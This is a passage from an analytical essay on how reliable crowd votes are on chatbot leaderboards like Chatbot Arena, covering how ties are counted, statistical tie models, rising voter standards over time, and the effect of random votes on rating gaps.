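The 52% is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not say in its essay how it picked the votes, how many people judged each battle, whether they knew the models' names or the visitor's choice, or how often they agreed with each other. It also does not say how it handled ties, so the number could mean two very different things.

If all 500 votes were decisive and Surge's staff also had to choose a winner, the staff agreed with visitors 48% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. Votes of that quality could not have given GPT-4-Turbo an 81% win rate over Llama-2-13B, or produced a correlation of 0.88 with expert scores across a field of image models. The sample would have to be unusual, perhaps because Surge focused on battles it already thought visitors had judged wrongly.

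Surge's 52% disagreement rate is much less remarkable if ties count as separate verdicts. With ties included, experts and visitors in the VisionArena sample disagreed on 44% of battles, and the experts disagreed with each other on 41%. The rate could be higher still in a sample of battles between two strong models, where even careful raters often disagree. If so, Surge found roughly what others found but described it more harshly. Its essay calls the votes its staff disagreed with "wrong", which assumes that every battle has a right answer and that the staff always found it.

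Surge also has a commercial reason to reach this conclusion. It sells ratings by paid, vetted people, and a free leaderboard that AI companies trust competes with that product. The checks that favored the crowd have the opposite conflict of interest, since Chatbot Arena's own team ran the 2024 comparison and people who worked on the platform wrote *VisionArena*. Unlike Surge, those papers reported enough about their samples for an outsider to redo the arithmetic.

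Arena does not seem to have published a direct reply to the charge that visitors vote for false statements. In an introduction to the site, LMArena made a general case for public voting, describing human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and arguing that everyone should be able to help shape AI. This does not rebut the charge, but it implies that a vote records what somebody liked. On that view, a visitor who liked the wrong answer about Dorothy did not vote incorrectly.

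There is some evidence against Surge's claim that visitors are "not even trying." *RSI Arena* (2026), a platform that ran for a few days around an AI conference in San Francisco, included some battles in which one of the two answers was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Many of those voters were presumably researchers, so the general public might do worse. Spotting an off-topic answer also takes far less effort than spotting a wrong detail, such as the size of a cake pan.

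### Predictable votes and correct votes

If votes were essentially random, nothing could predict them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried to predict 4,676 votes from a public Chatbot Arena dataset by having three AI models judge the same answers under five wordings of the instructions. The battles covered creative writing, coding, factual questions and persuasion.

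When the judges graded answers from 1 to 5, a single model with a single set of instructions matched the human vote in 67.0% of battles, and the average over all models and wordings matched it in 72.5%, both excluding ties. When the judges instead compared the two answers directly, averaging raised the match only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging removes the quirks of one judge and one set of instructions, but not those of the person who cast the vote. Some of the remaining 27.5% of mismatches must therefore come from visitors who clicked carelessly or wanted something that the average reader would not.

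The best of these figures is almost identical to the 72% agreement between visitors and human experts on VisionArena. It is also fairly close to the 2024 result, in which GPT-4 as a judge agreed with visitors in 75.6% of battles in both pairings. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but an averaged panel of AI judges seems to predict a visitor's vote about as well as a human expert does. Together with the expert checks, this agreement shows that Arena votes are not random.

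Agreement between crowd votes and expert judgments does not show that the votes are correct, since judges who share a taste for long answers will agree whether or not those answers are better. The simple accuracy model does not account for such shared preferences. It treats agreement as a sign that both raters found the better answer, which is justified only if their errors are independent.

A made-up example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose two raters pick the longer answer in 30% of battles without thinking about it, and the longer answer is better in only half of those. In the other 70% they judge carefully and independently, and each is right 85% of the time. Then

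```
agreement      = 0.30 + 0.70 × (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.82
true accuracy  = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.85     = 0.745
```

Applying the formula to the 82% agreement alone would suggest that the raters were right 90% of the time. Their shared habit raised this estimate even though it lowered their actual accuracy.

Visitors tend to favor longer answers. Chou and colleagues added style features to the Bradley-Terry fit, so that each vote could depend on differences in length and formatting as well as on the models. Length had by far the largest effect, with an overall coefficient of 0.27, compared with 0.05 for bold text and slightly below zero for lists. The length coefficient was 0.46 for requests to describe an image and 0.36 for creative writing, but 0.19 for homework questions and 0.20 for coding. People seem to rely on length most when they have nothing definite to check. Since everyone can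 see how long an answer is, this kind of influence makes raters agree.

A preference for longer answers may not be an error, since a longer description of an image may contain more of what the voter wanted to know. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 decisive votes on the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, points out that an earlier attempt to adjust a ranking for style changed the order of the models but did not settle whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Longer answers also tend to contain lists and bold text, so it is hard to tell whether voters liked the length or the formatting. Compar:IA presents its ranking as a measure of preference, not of factual accuracy.

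Learning whether voters reward false answers requires checking the answers, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) did for 50 conversations in which users had chosen between responses. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 responses made factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title credited to a real author. Two errors concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the United States.

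In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that both Surge and its targets are partly right. Visitors do sometimes vote for false answers, as Surge says, and the errors are often ones that few people would catch without looking them up. But most of these conversations had little in them to get wrong, so even a perfect fact-checker would have had to vote on other grounds. The user's expertise also matters, as when an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model on the subject until it made something up.

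## What ties and "both are bad" votes mean, and how they are counted

More than a third of arena votes pick no winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors voted "tie" in 18.7% of them and "both are bad" in 17.0%. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share of draws, meaning votes of either kind, at roughly 30% to 40% in each of three later public datasets of text, search and image battles.

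Some published tie rates look lower. *leaderbot*, a PyPI package for ranking chatbots, lists ties in 20% to 25% of each top-20 model's battles. It probably leaves out "both are bad" votes. Leaving them out of the 2023–24 log would give a tie rate of 22.5%, or 18.7 ties per 83 remaining votes.

LMSYS offered the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons to visitors who were unsure. A "tie" can therefore mean that the two answers were identical, that they were good in different ways, or that the visitor couldn't tell which was right, and the log doesn't record the visitor's reason.

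### Half a win for each side

A "tie" or "both are bad" vote usually counts as half a win for each model. Chen and colleagues follow this rule when they compute scores. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also follows it, with buttons that read "both good" and "both bad". In a Bradley-Terry fit, half a win for each side favors scores that give both models a 50% chance of winning, so either vote counts as evidence that the two models are equally strong.

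Suppose models A and B meet in 100 battles. A wins 44, B wins 22, and visitors call 18 a tie and 16 "both are bad". If both kinds of vote count as draws, worth half a win to each model, A has 44 + 17 = 61 and B has 22 + 17 = 39. Odds of 61 to 39 correspond to a gap of 78 points on the Elo scale. A won two thirds of the decisive votes, which alone would give a gap of 120 points, so counting the draws brings the two scores 42 points closer together.

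In general, if w is A's share of the decisive votes and t is the share of draws, then

```
A's share under the half-win rule = 0.5 + (1 − t) × (w − 0.5)
```

so A's lead over 50% shrinks in proportion to the share of draws. If every pair of models drew equally often, all the gaps would shrink by a similar factor and the order of the models would barely change. Chen and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Scores computed without any draws had a correlation of 0.999 with scores that included them. That figure covers a field of 129 models of very different quality, so it does not rule out a few swaps between neighbors with nearly equal scores.

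The rule also makes little difference to whether the votes can separate two models. In the example, the 95% margin of error, computed from the observed variation in the votes, is about 56 points on the 78-point gap and about 89 points on the 120-point gap. Each gap exceeds its margin of error by about the same factor. The 34 draws add to the vote count but provide almost no evidence about which model is better.

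Draws change what a predicted win rate means. LMArena describes its published ranking code as a Bradley-Terry model with an extension for style and mentions no separate model for ties, so the half-win rule is probably still in use. If so, the 55% predicted win rate of November 2026's top model against the fifteenth counts each draw as half a win. If 36% of the votes between them were draws, the top model would win about 37% of the battles and lose about 27%, which would give it 58% of the decisive votes.

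### Dropping ties or modeling them

The simplest alternative is to drop the draws and fit only the decisive votes. This gives the 120-point gap in the example, but the resulting scores can't be used to predict how often two chatbots will draw, because the Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes. Two statistical models from the 1960s and 1970s add a draw as a third outcome.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a voter perceives the gap between two competitors with some random error. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains the idea: if the perceived difference is below a threshold, the judge can't tell the two apart and declares a tie. With scores a and b and threshold h,

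```
P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a + h))
P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b + h))
P(tie)    = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)
```

If h is zero, ties disappear and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry again.

Davidson's model, from 1970, gives ties a weight of their own, v:

```
P(A wins) = e^a / D
P(B wins) = e^b / D
P(tie)    = v × e^((a + b)/2) / D
where D   = e^a + e^b + v × e^((a + b)/2)
```

Under this formula, the odds that A wins rather than B depend only on the two scores, not on v. For a single pair of models, Davidson's model therefore gives the same gap as dropping the ties. The table compares the rules on the 100 battles from the example, counting both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as ties.

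| Rule | Gap between A and B | Predicts ties? |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 78 points | No |
| Rao-Kupper | 89 points | Yes |
| Davidson | 120 points | Yes |
| Drop the ties | 120 points | No |

Each of these gaps is correct under its own formula, because putting it back into that formula reproduces the votes it was meant to fit. But 100-point leads calculated under different rules are not equivalent.

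The order of the models is less sensitive to how ties are counted. According to the 2014 paper, if every pair has met equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors exactly as a points system would with two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. This is equivalent to counting a tie as half a win. Some pairs in Arena have met far more often than others, so the two rankings match only approximately there.

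Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) applied both models to Chatbot Arena votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. With a single threshold for all pairs, the Rao-Kupper model's predictions were off by 10% to 20%. A plausible reason is that some pairs of chatbots give more similar answers than their scores suggest. The researchers therefore let the threshold differ from pair to pair. A separate threshold for each of several thousand pairs would need too many parameters, so they built the thresholds from a few parameters per chatbot.

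They report that this brought the predicted win and tie rates much closer to the observed ones. Some of the improvement may be overfitting. In a worked example on PyPI, the extra tie parameters cut the Davidson model's error by about a fifth on the votes used to fit it, but by only about 2% on votes held back for testing. (The example uses the simplest version of the extension.)

The better tie predictions hardly affected the ranking. Stoica and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 variants of their models, which differed in how they handled ties and in other respects. Any two of these rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 96%, so they put at least 98% of all pairs of chatbots in the same order. The rankings agreed most closely at the top.

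### The case for ignoring draws

Tang and colleagues questioned whether a draw should change the scores at all. They tested four rating systems that update after every battle: Elo, an online version of Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 from chess, and TrueSkill, designed for matchmaking on Xbox Live. In all four, a draw moves the two ratings toward each other. In Elo, for example, a model rated 1500 is expected to score 0.64 against one rated 1400. A draw counts as 0.5, so with a step size K of 32, the higher-rated model loses 4.5 rating points and its opponent gains 4.5.

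The datasets held 106,000 text battles, 24,000 search battles and 30,000 image battles. Tang and colleagues went through each dataset in chronological order, predicting every result from the current ratings before updating them. TrueSkill predicts draws by itself, but the other three systems predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning were within a set margin of each other. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, though the systems still had to predict them.

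Leaving out updates could change accuracy simply because the ratings are based on less data. As a control, the researchers also dropped the same number of votes at random, whether decisive or draws. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy over the three datasets.

| Rating system | Draw updates skipped | Random updates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry (online) | +1.1% | −0.1% |
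| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

Skipping draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. The gains were small in absolute terms. For Bradley-Terry on image battles, accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%, or one more correct prediction in every 200 battles. The systems also got better at predicting draws, so the gains did not come from predicting winners better at the expense of draws.

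To find out what draws depend on, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, if 35% of other battles ended in a draw, about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts would. Both results make sense, since two chatbots are likely to both answer an easy question correctly, and two correct answers to a factual question such as "What is the capital of France?" are hard to tell apart.

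Draws were about equally common whatever the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where they were 4 to 11% less likely. Tang and colleagues concluded that draws reflect the question more than how evenly matched the models are.

### What the draw study can and cannot establish

The results are good evidence that these four systems use draws badly. They do not show that draws contain no information about the models, because useful information can also do harm when a formula handles it incorrectly. The study compared the usual treatment of draws with ignoring them. It did not test a system that gives ties their own probability, as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models do.

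Part of the gain may also come from the step size. Under the half-win rule, a draw rate of 36% shrinks the rating gaps that the updates converge toward by about a third. Chance in the decisive votes still moves the ratings with the same K, so the ratings become noisier relative to those gaps. For closely matched models, skipping draws has nearly the same effect as keeping them and lowering K by a third. The random control doesn't test for this, because dropping all kinds of votes equally leaves the gaps unchanged.

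The results fit this explanation. Elo, which has a fixed K, gained the most. As the study defines them, Elo and online Bradley-Terry differ mainly in their step sizes. Yet with draws included, Bradley-Terry was already more accurate than Elo, by 2.3 percentage points on search battles and 4.2 points on image battles. Tang and colleagues describe tuning the draw margin, but not the step size. Tuning K separately with and without draws would show how much of the gain remains.

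The published leaderboard should be less affected, because Arena has fitted all votes at once since December 2023, which requires no step size.

The weak link between draws and rating gaps is also consistent with both classical tie models. They assume that voters call a tie when two competitors seem close, but they predict that the tie rate barely changes with the rating gap unless the competitors are badly mismatched. The table shows the predicted tie rate if equally strong chatbots tie 36% of the time.

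| Better model's share of decisive votes | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 36% |
| 67% | 35% | 34% |
| 80% | 31% | 29% |
| 90% | 25% | 20% |

In the text dataset, the higher-rated model won only about 61% of decisive votes, so most battles were between fairly close models. If the better model won 80% of decisive votes in the most uneven tenth of battles, the two formulas would predict that draws there were 0.8 to 0.9 times as likely as on average. Tang and colleagues measured 0.89 to 0.96, so draws were modestly less sensitive to the gap between models than the formulas predict. A single draw is weak evidence of the size of that gap, even if voters use the button exactly as Rao and Kupper assumed.

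Prompt difficulty clearly affected the draw rate only at a rating of 0. At ratings from 1 to 5, the draw rate did not differ significantly from average, so difficulty does not explain why so many battles on ordinary prompts end in draws. The threshold for a tie probably varies between people as well as between prompts, since in most disagreements on MT-Bench one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie.

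Pooling ties with "both are bad" votes may have hidden part of the effect of difficulty. Easy questions should produce more ties, because both models get them right, while hard questions should produce more "both are bad" votes, because both models get them wrong. If one share falls as the other rises, the total can stay flat even if difficulty strongly affects both. Counting the two kinds of vote separately in the same 3,000 battles would show whether this happened.

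### Two good answers and two bad ones

Unlike a tie, a "both are bad" vote judges the quality of the two answers rather than the difference between them, so it need not mean that they are equal. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who has a minimum standard and presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of it. If the standard is 5 out of 10, answers worth 2 and 4 would get this vote, although the voter can see that the second is better. The half-win rule then records the two models as equals.

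This matters most on hard prompts. If model A won 8 battles on 100 difficult math questions, model B won 2, and visitors rejected both answers in the other 90, the half-win rule would give A 53% and a lead of 21 points. Counting only the decisive votes would give A 80% and a lead of 241 points. The 241-point lead is more useful for choosing which model to try on such a question, but neither lead measures how often both models failed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on either one.

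The same problem could distort the scale of the whole leaderboard. Two weak models should both fail more often than two strong ones, so the half-win rule would shrink the score gaps at the bottom more than those at the top.

There is also direct evidence that the tie and "both are bad" buttons measure different things. Between 2023 and 2024, visitors became more likely to reject both answers from the same unchanged models, but the share of ties stayed about the same.

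By contrast, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of a later Arena dataset, counts a tie as 0.5 for each model but "both are bad" as 0 for each, the same as a loss. In the first example, with 18 ties and 16 "both are bad" votes, A's average would be 0.53 and B's 0.31. These add up to 0.16 less than 1 because 16% of the votes were "both are bad". An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can't use this coding, because its formula always treats one model's loss as the other's win.

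Arena researchers Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained a language model to predict how the chatbots would rank on a given prompt. One version uses a "grounded" form of the Rao-Kupper model, in which "both are bad" has its own probability. The tendency to tie can also vary with the prompt, which is close to what Tang and colleagues later recommended.

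A simplified formula shows how this works. Treat the voter's minimum standard as a third contestant with a fixed strength of 1, and let A and B have strengths u and w. Then

```
P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + u + w)
```

Two models with a strength of 1 each would both fail a third of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for two models with a strength of 9 each. Each pair is evenly matched, so ordinary Bradley-Terry scores would not distinguish the two pairs. The grounded scores would, because they also measure each model against the voters' standard, but they therefore depend on that standard staying the same.

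Even this formula can't determine which of two rejected answers the voter would have preferred. Arena could add a second question after "both are bad" to find out, but this would require an extra click, and LMSYS designed the site to require as little effort from visitors as possible.

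## Whether voters judge the same way over time

No general-purpose arena appears to have published a direct test of whether its visitors vote the same way when shown the same comparison again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out the same gap in the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, since people rarely rate the same output twice in the most widely used datasets. The direct evidence comes from one specialist platform and one small study with paid participants.

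### The same battle twice

On SciArena, a site built by researchers at Yale, New York University and the Allen Institute for AI, scientists ask questions about the research literature and compare two long answers with citations. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the original raters to rejudge 100 battles from each of four fields after at least two weeks. The raters gave the same verdict 94% of the time. A second researcher with a similar background agreed with the original rater on 82% of the battles. Corrected for chance, these agreement rates are 0.91 and 0.76.

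Together they give a rough idea of where disagreement comes from. Suppose each researcher has a settled view of every battle and departs from it by accident with probability e, and that two researchers' settled views coincide in a share s of battles. Then

```
self-consistency = (1 − e)² + e²              = 0.94, so e ≈ 0.03
agreement        = s × 0.94 + (1 − s) × 0.06  = 0.82, so s ≈ 0.86
```

On these assumptions, a researcher mistakenly voted against their own view about 3% of the time, while two researchers held different views on about 14% of battles, so most of their disagreement was a lasting difference of opinion. The calculation treats every vote as a choice between two answers, which is nearly true because 89% of SciArena's votes were decisive. The results by field fit this explanation, since researchers in the humanities and social sciences had the lowest agreement with each other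 of any field (78%) and the highest agreement with themselves (96%).

Visitors to a public arena are unlikely to match the 94% self-consistency of SciArena's raters, who had each published at least two papers and completed an hour of training. The raters also judged plain text without bold type or headings, and some may have remembered the answers from their first vote.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Ten paid participants compared pairs of stored answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then repeated the task three days later. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to personal facts about the participant and one without. Participants preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of their choices when they had first rated the preferred answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated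 it "slightly better". That difference could be due to chance in such a small sample, but it would fit with close calls being unstable.

A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so the 68% does not mean that participants reversed their preference a third of the time. Still, SciArena's raters were much more consistent, and fresher memories can't explain the difference, since they waited longer before judging again. Their expertise probably helped. The choice of battles probably did too, because two answers from one model tend to be closer in quality than answers from a strong model and a weak one. Battles between today's top models may be similarly close. If so, a good part of the disagreement between voters on those battles may come from people who would
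 also judge differently a second time, though ten participants are too few to settle it.

People also seem only weakly committed to these choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 paid participants pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so participants had to remember the text to notice a swap. Someone who had forgotten the wording might still make the same choice if shown both answers again.

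### Verdicts on models that did not change

For Chatbot Arena, the evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues used the public vote log to study whether visitors' judgments of the same models changed over time. They kept only models with fixed versions, which were either dated releases that a company promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, or models whose files anyone can download. They dropped 23 names, such as "claude-1", that could refer to a model that changed over time. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs drawn from 106 models.

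The raw share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, even though the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Better models should have received fewer "both are bad" votes, so the flat share suggests that something else offset the improvement.

To isolate it, Chen and colleagues gave every pair of models its own baseline, known as a model-pair fixed effect:

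```
chance of "both are bad" = baseline of the pair + β × months since May 2023
```

Suppose visitors reject both answers in 10% of battles between two strong models and 30% of battles between two weak ones, and a month later the figures are 12% and 32%. Then β is 2 points a month, even if the site now shows the strong pair more often. The table gives the estimated monthly changes in percentage points.

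| | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Decisive votes | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Ties | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The first two rows are far outside sampling error (the 1.71 has a standard error of 0.18), and the last two are within it. Visitors increasingly rejected both answers in battles where they would once have picked a winner.

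However, few pairs stayed in service for long. Half of the votes came from pairs that the site had served for about two months or less, and 92% came from 2024. The long-run rise of 17.8 points between May 2023 and August 2024 is therefore pieced together from many short, overlapping comparisons. Among the few pairs in service for at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

The most direct evidence comes from fourteen model pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. This comparison uses no regression, and the models range from small open ones to some of the strongest systems of 2023.

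The stronger model's share was stable only in 2024. Over the seven and a half months covered that year, it changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction (95% interval), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its starting level, then partly recovered by December. The fall may mean little, because there were few votes on few models at the time, but inattentive voting would also move the share toward 50%.

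### Other explanations for the rise

Controlling for differences in prompts, which may have been harder in 2024, lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. The controls are the log's labels for each prompt's language, whether it involves code or math, and seven aspects of difficulty, which a language model assigned afterward using the same criteria for all years. The trend is 1.30 points on easy English prompts without follow-up questions and at least 1.52 in each of the seven most common languages.

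These labels are crude. Even combined with prompt and conversation length, they explain only 2% of the variation in votes within a pair. Chen and colleagues estimated that all prompt features together would need to explain about 23% of the variation to cancel the trend, if unrecorded differences between prompts bias it as strongly as the recorded ones do. That seems like a lot for single yes-or-no votes, but the estimate rests on an assumption about data nobody has. Comparing votes on identical prompts would be a better test. On prompts flagged in the log as recurring very often, the trend is 1.61 points with a margin of error of 1.9, which is too wide to be much use.

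A company can also serve an unchanged model with different hidden instructions or a tighter length limit. Such changes often alter how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the answer lengths of 40 models changed over time, and classed only eight models as stable. The others may not have changed, since different prompts can also call for longer answers. The trend was 1.16 points a month for pairs of stable models, and 0.97 when both were also dated releases.

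That is well below 1.71, but visitors also rejected both answers less often in these battles to begin with, 10.8% of the time compared with 17.1% in the full sample. Relative to those rates, the monthly rise was about 9% in these battles and 10% in the full sample. Changes in serving therefore seem to explain little of the rise.

The battle page changed 56 times during the period. Comparing only votes cast between consecutive changes gives a trend of 1.03 points, and using only the eleven largest changes as dividing lines gives 2.61 points. The average jump at a large change was 1.6 points, the same as at the comparison dates Chen and colleagues picked. They had to rely on the dates when developers changed the code, and visitors may have seen the changes on different dates.

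Two larger jumps are harder to explain by a gradual change in standards. "Both are bad" rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when traffic grew from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day. The launch of GPT-4o may have suddenly raised expectations, although a new top model in April coincided with a fall of 1.3 points. An influx of new visitors with different prompts could explain the August jump. Leaving out that last week lowers the overall trend to 1.56 points but does not eliminate the rise.

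### Regular voters and newcomers

To check whether later visitors were simply harsher, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among the 24,508 voters in the log whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month on the same pairs of models, slightly faster than in the full sample. If each "voter" in the log is one person, a change in who voted can't explain this rise.

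The log identifies voters by a scrambled version of their network address, though. People in a household, an office or a university may share one address, and someone who votes from home and then from a phone may have two. If different people use an address over time, the votes recorded under it may change too.

A stricter comparison is limited to the same voter judging the same pair of models, with votes more than a month apart. The trend is 2.30 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.3, based on 11,642 votes from only 1,292 addresses. Because the data include more than two thousand pairs, an address usually has to vote many times to get the same pair again, so this group may include unusually many shared networks.

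"Same pair" means the same two models, but the prompts and answers may differ. A visitor might have asked them for a recipe in January and for help with a tax form in June. The log contains no prompts or answers, as *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), which uses the same file, also notes. The 2.30 points therefore do not measure self-consistency as SciArena's 94% does, because SciArena had people judge the same text twice. Someone who has used chatbots for half a year may bring harder problems to them, and would then look like a stricter judge in the log. Adding the prompt labels leaves the trend at 2.24, but this accounts for difficulty only to the extent that the labels capture it.

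Newcomers became harsher too. Among the first recorded votes from each address, the share for "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. A first vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers in August 2024 than in May 2023, so practice on the site can't be the whole explanation. Most newcomers in 2024 had probably used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot elsewhere, and may have arrived with higher expectations. Some were presumably returning visitors with new addresses, and the later newcomers may also have been different kinds of people from the earlier ones.

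If voters adapt to better AI, they seem to do so slowly, since seeing a stronger model in one battle did not make them harsher in the next. The data also can't establish that better AI changed how voters judge, because the average strength of the models rose almost linearly over time, and anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. The votes also don't show whether voters demand more or read more closely and spot more flaws.

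### Why the choice can hold steady while the standard rises

The simplified formula for "both are bad" in the previous section fixed the voter's standard at a strength of 1. To let the standard move, call its strength r. Leaving out ties, and with u and w again the strengths of models A and B,

```
P(both are bad) = r / (r + u + w)
P(A wins)       = u / (r + u + w)
P(B wins)       = w / (r + u + w)
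```

If u = 2 and w = 1, raising r from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of "both are bad" votes from 14% to 25%. A's share falls from 57% to 50% and B's from 29% to 25%, but A still wins two thirds of the decisive votes because the standard does not affect the ratio of A's wins to B's.

The 2024 votes matched this formula's prediction, but voters need not follow it. If a higher standard mostly eliminated battles that the stronger model used to win, that model's share of the remaining decisive votes would fall.

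Chen and colleagues draw on older psychological research to explain why voters' willingness to call both answers unacceptable may change over time. Voters can pick the better of two answers by comparing them on the screen, but to call both unacceptable they must rely on a remembered idea of a good answer, which can shift with experience. Ghafouri and colleagues found extreme cases of unstable absolute scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Because the researchers had searched for inconsistent ratings, these cases don't show how common the problem is.

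The rising standard can still affect published scores when "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes and 19% of battles end in an ordinary tie. If "both are bad" votes then rise from 10% to 24% of battles, about the increase seen in 2024, the gap between the models shrinks from 84 Elo points to 67, even though neither the models nor visitors' preferences between them have changed.

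The order of the models could be affected too, because a fit that pools several years of votes combines older models' battles from a lenient period with newer models' battles from a stricter one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that as prompts change and the site retires models, old battles become a poorer guide to how models would perform now. This would happen even if every voter's standard stayed fixed.

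### Correcting for the drift

Votes on models that never change can show whether voters' judgments shift over time. Chen and colleagues examined 18 such models, each with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. "Both are bad" votes became significantly more common for 17 of them, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

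For each model, the researchers used unchanged pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that amount from the verdicts on the model's own battles. If rejections rose by 8 points over some months in a model's battles and by 7 points in battles without it, the corrected rise is 1 point.

The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, a drop of about 86%. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall. The correction for each model used only other models' battles, so its success is good evidence that the drift was common to all of them. The 17 models came from different companies, so it is unlikely that they all deteriorated at similar rates by coincidence.

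Subtracting the other models' trend removes the effect of any shared cause, whether voters' standards rose, prompts became harder for every model, or a change to the site annoyed every visitor. The correction therefore supports the claim that the models were not the cause, but it adds little evidence that voters' standards rose rather than their questions getting harder.

It also removes some changes that a buyer might want to know about. If people now need more from a chatbot, an old model serves them less well than it did. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting one figure against a fixed standard and another against the current one. They also suggest asking every voter which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable.

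The public log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether voters' standards kept rising as fast as models improved over the next two years. To find out, Arena would have to keep some old models in its battles. Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts with stored answers would be an even stricter reference, because both the models and the text would stay the same. If returning visitors saw some of those stored battles twice, Arena could also measure their self-consistency directly.

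## Careless votes and questions with no better answer

If an arena showed returning visitors the same battle twice, some would change their vote because they had clicked without reading the first time, and others because neither answer was better. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) treats these as separate problems and divides poor votes into three kinds, based on how likely a vote of each kind is to go to either answer.

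A visitor who doesn't care, whom they call apathetic, casts a random vote. It goes to each answer half the time, whatever the answers say. A visitor who wants a particular model to win casts an adversarial vote, which goes to that model every time. The third kind is the arbitrary vote, from a visitor who reads two answers to an open-ended question, finds no good reason to prefer either and picks one anyway. It also goes to each answer half the time. (Adversarial votes push the ranking in a chosen direction, so they need separate treatment.)

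Many careless votes are not random, because they still depend on the answers. Surge AI describes visitors who skim and reward length and bold headings, which favors models that write that way. But a visitor who always clicks the left-hand answer votes at random with respect to the models, as long as the site shows each model on the left and right equally often.

### What random votes do to scores

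Suppose a share r of votes is random and model A would win a share p of the rest against model B. A's observed win rate is then

```
observed win rate = (1 − r) × p + r / 2
```

so A's lead over 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − r. The formula still holds if some random voters press "tie" or "both are bad", as long as each of those votes counts as half a win. The table converts the result to Elo points.

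| True win rate | True gap | Gap with 10% random votes | Gap with 30% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 55% | 35 | 31 | 24 |
| 66.7% | 120 | 108 | 83 |
| 90.9% | 400 | 327 | 226 |

Random votes shrink small rating gaps by about the same percentage as their share of all votes, and they shrink large gaps by more. If 30% of votes were random, a model that every attentive visitor preferred would win only 85% of its battles, which corresponds to a rating gap of 301 points.

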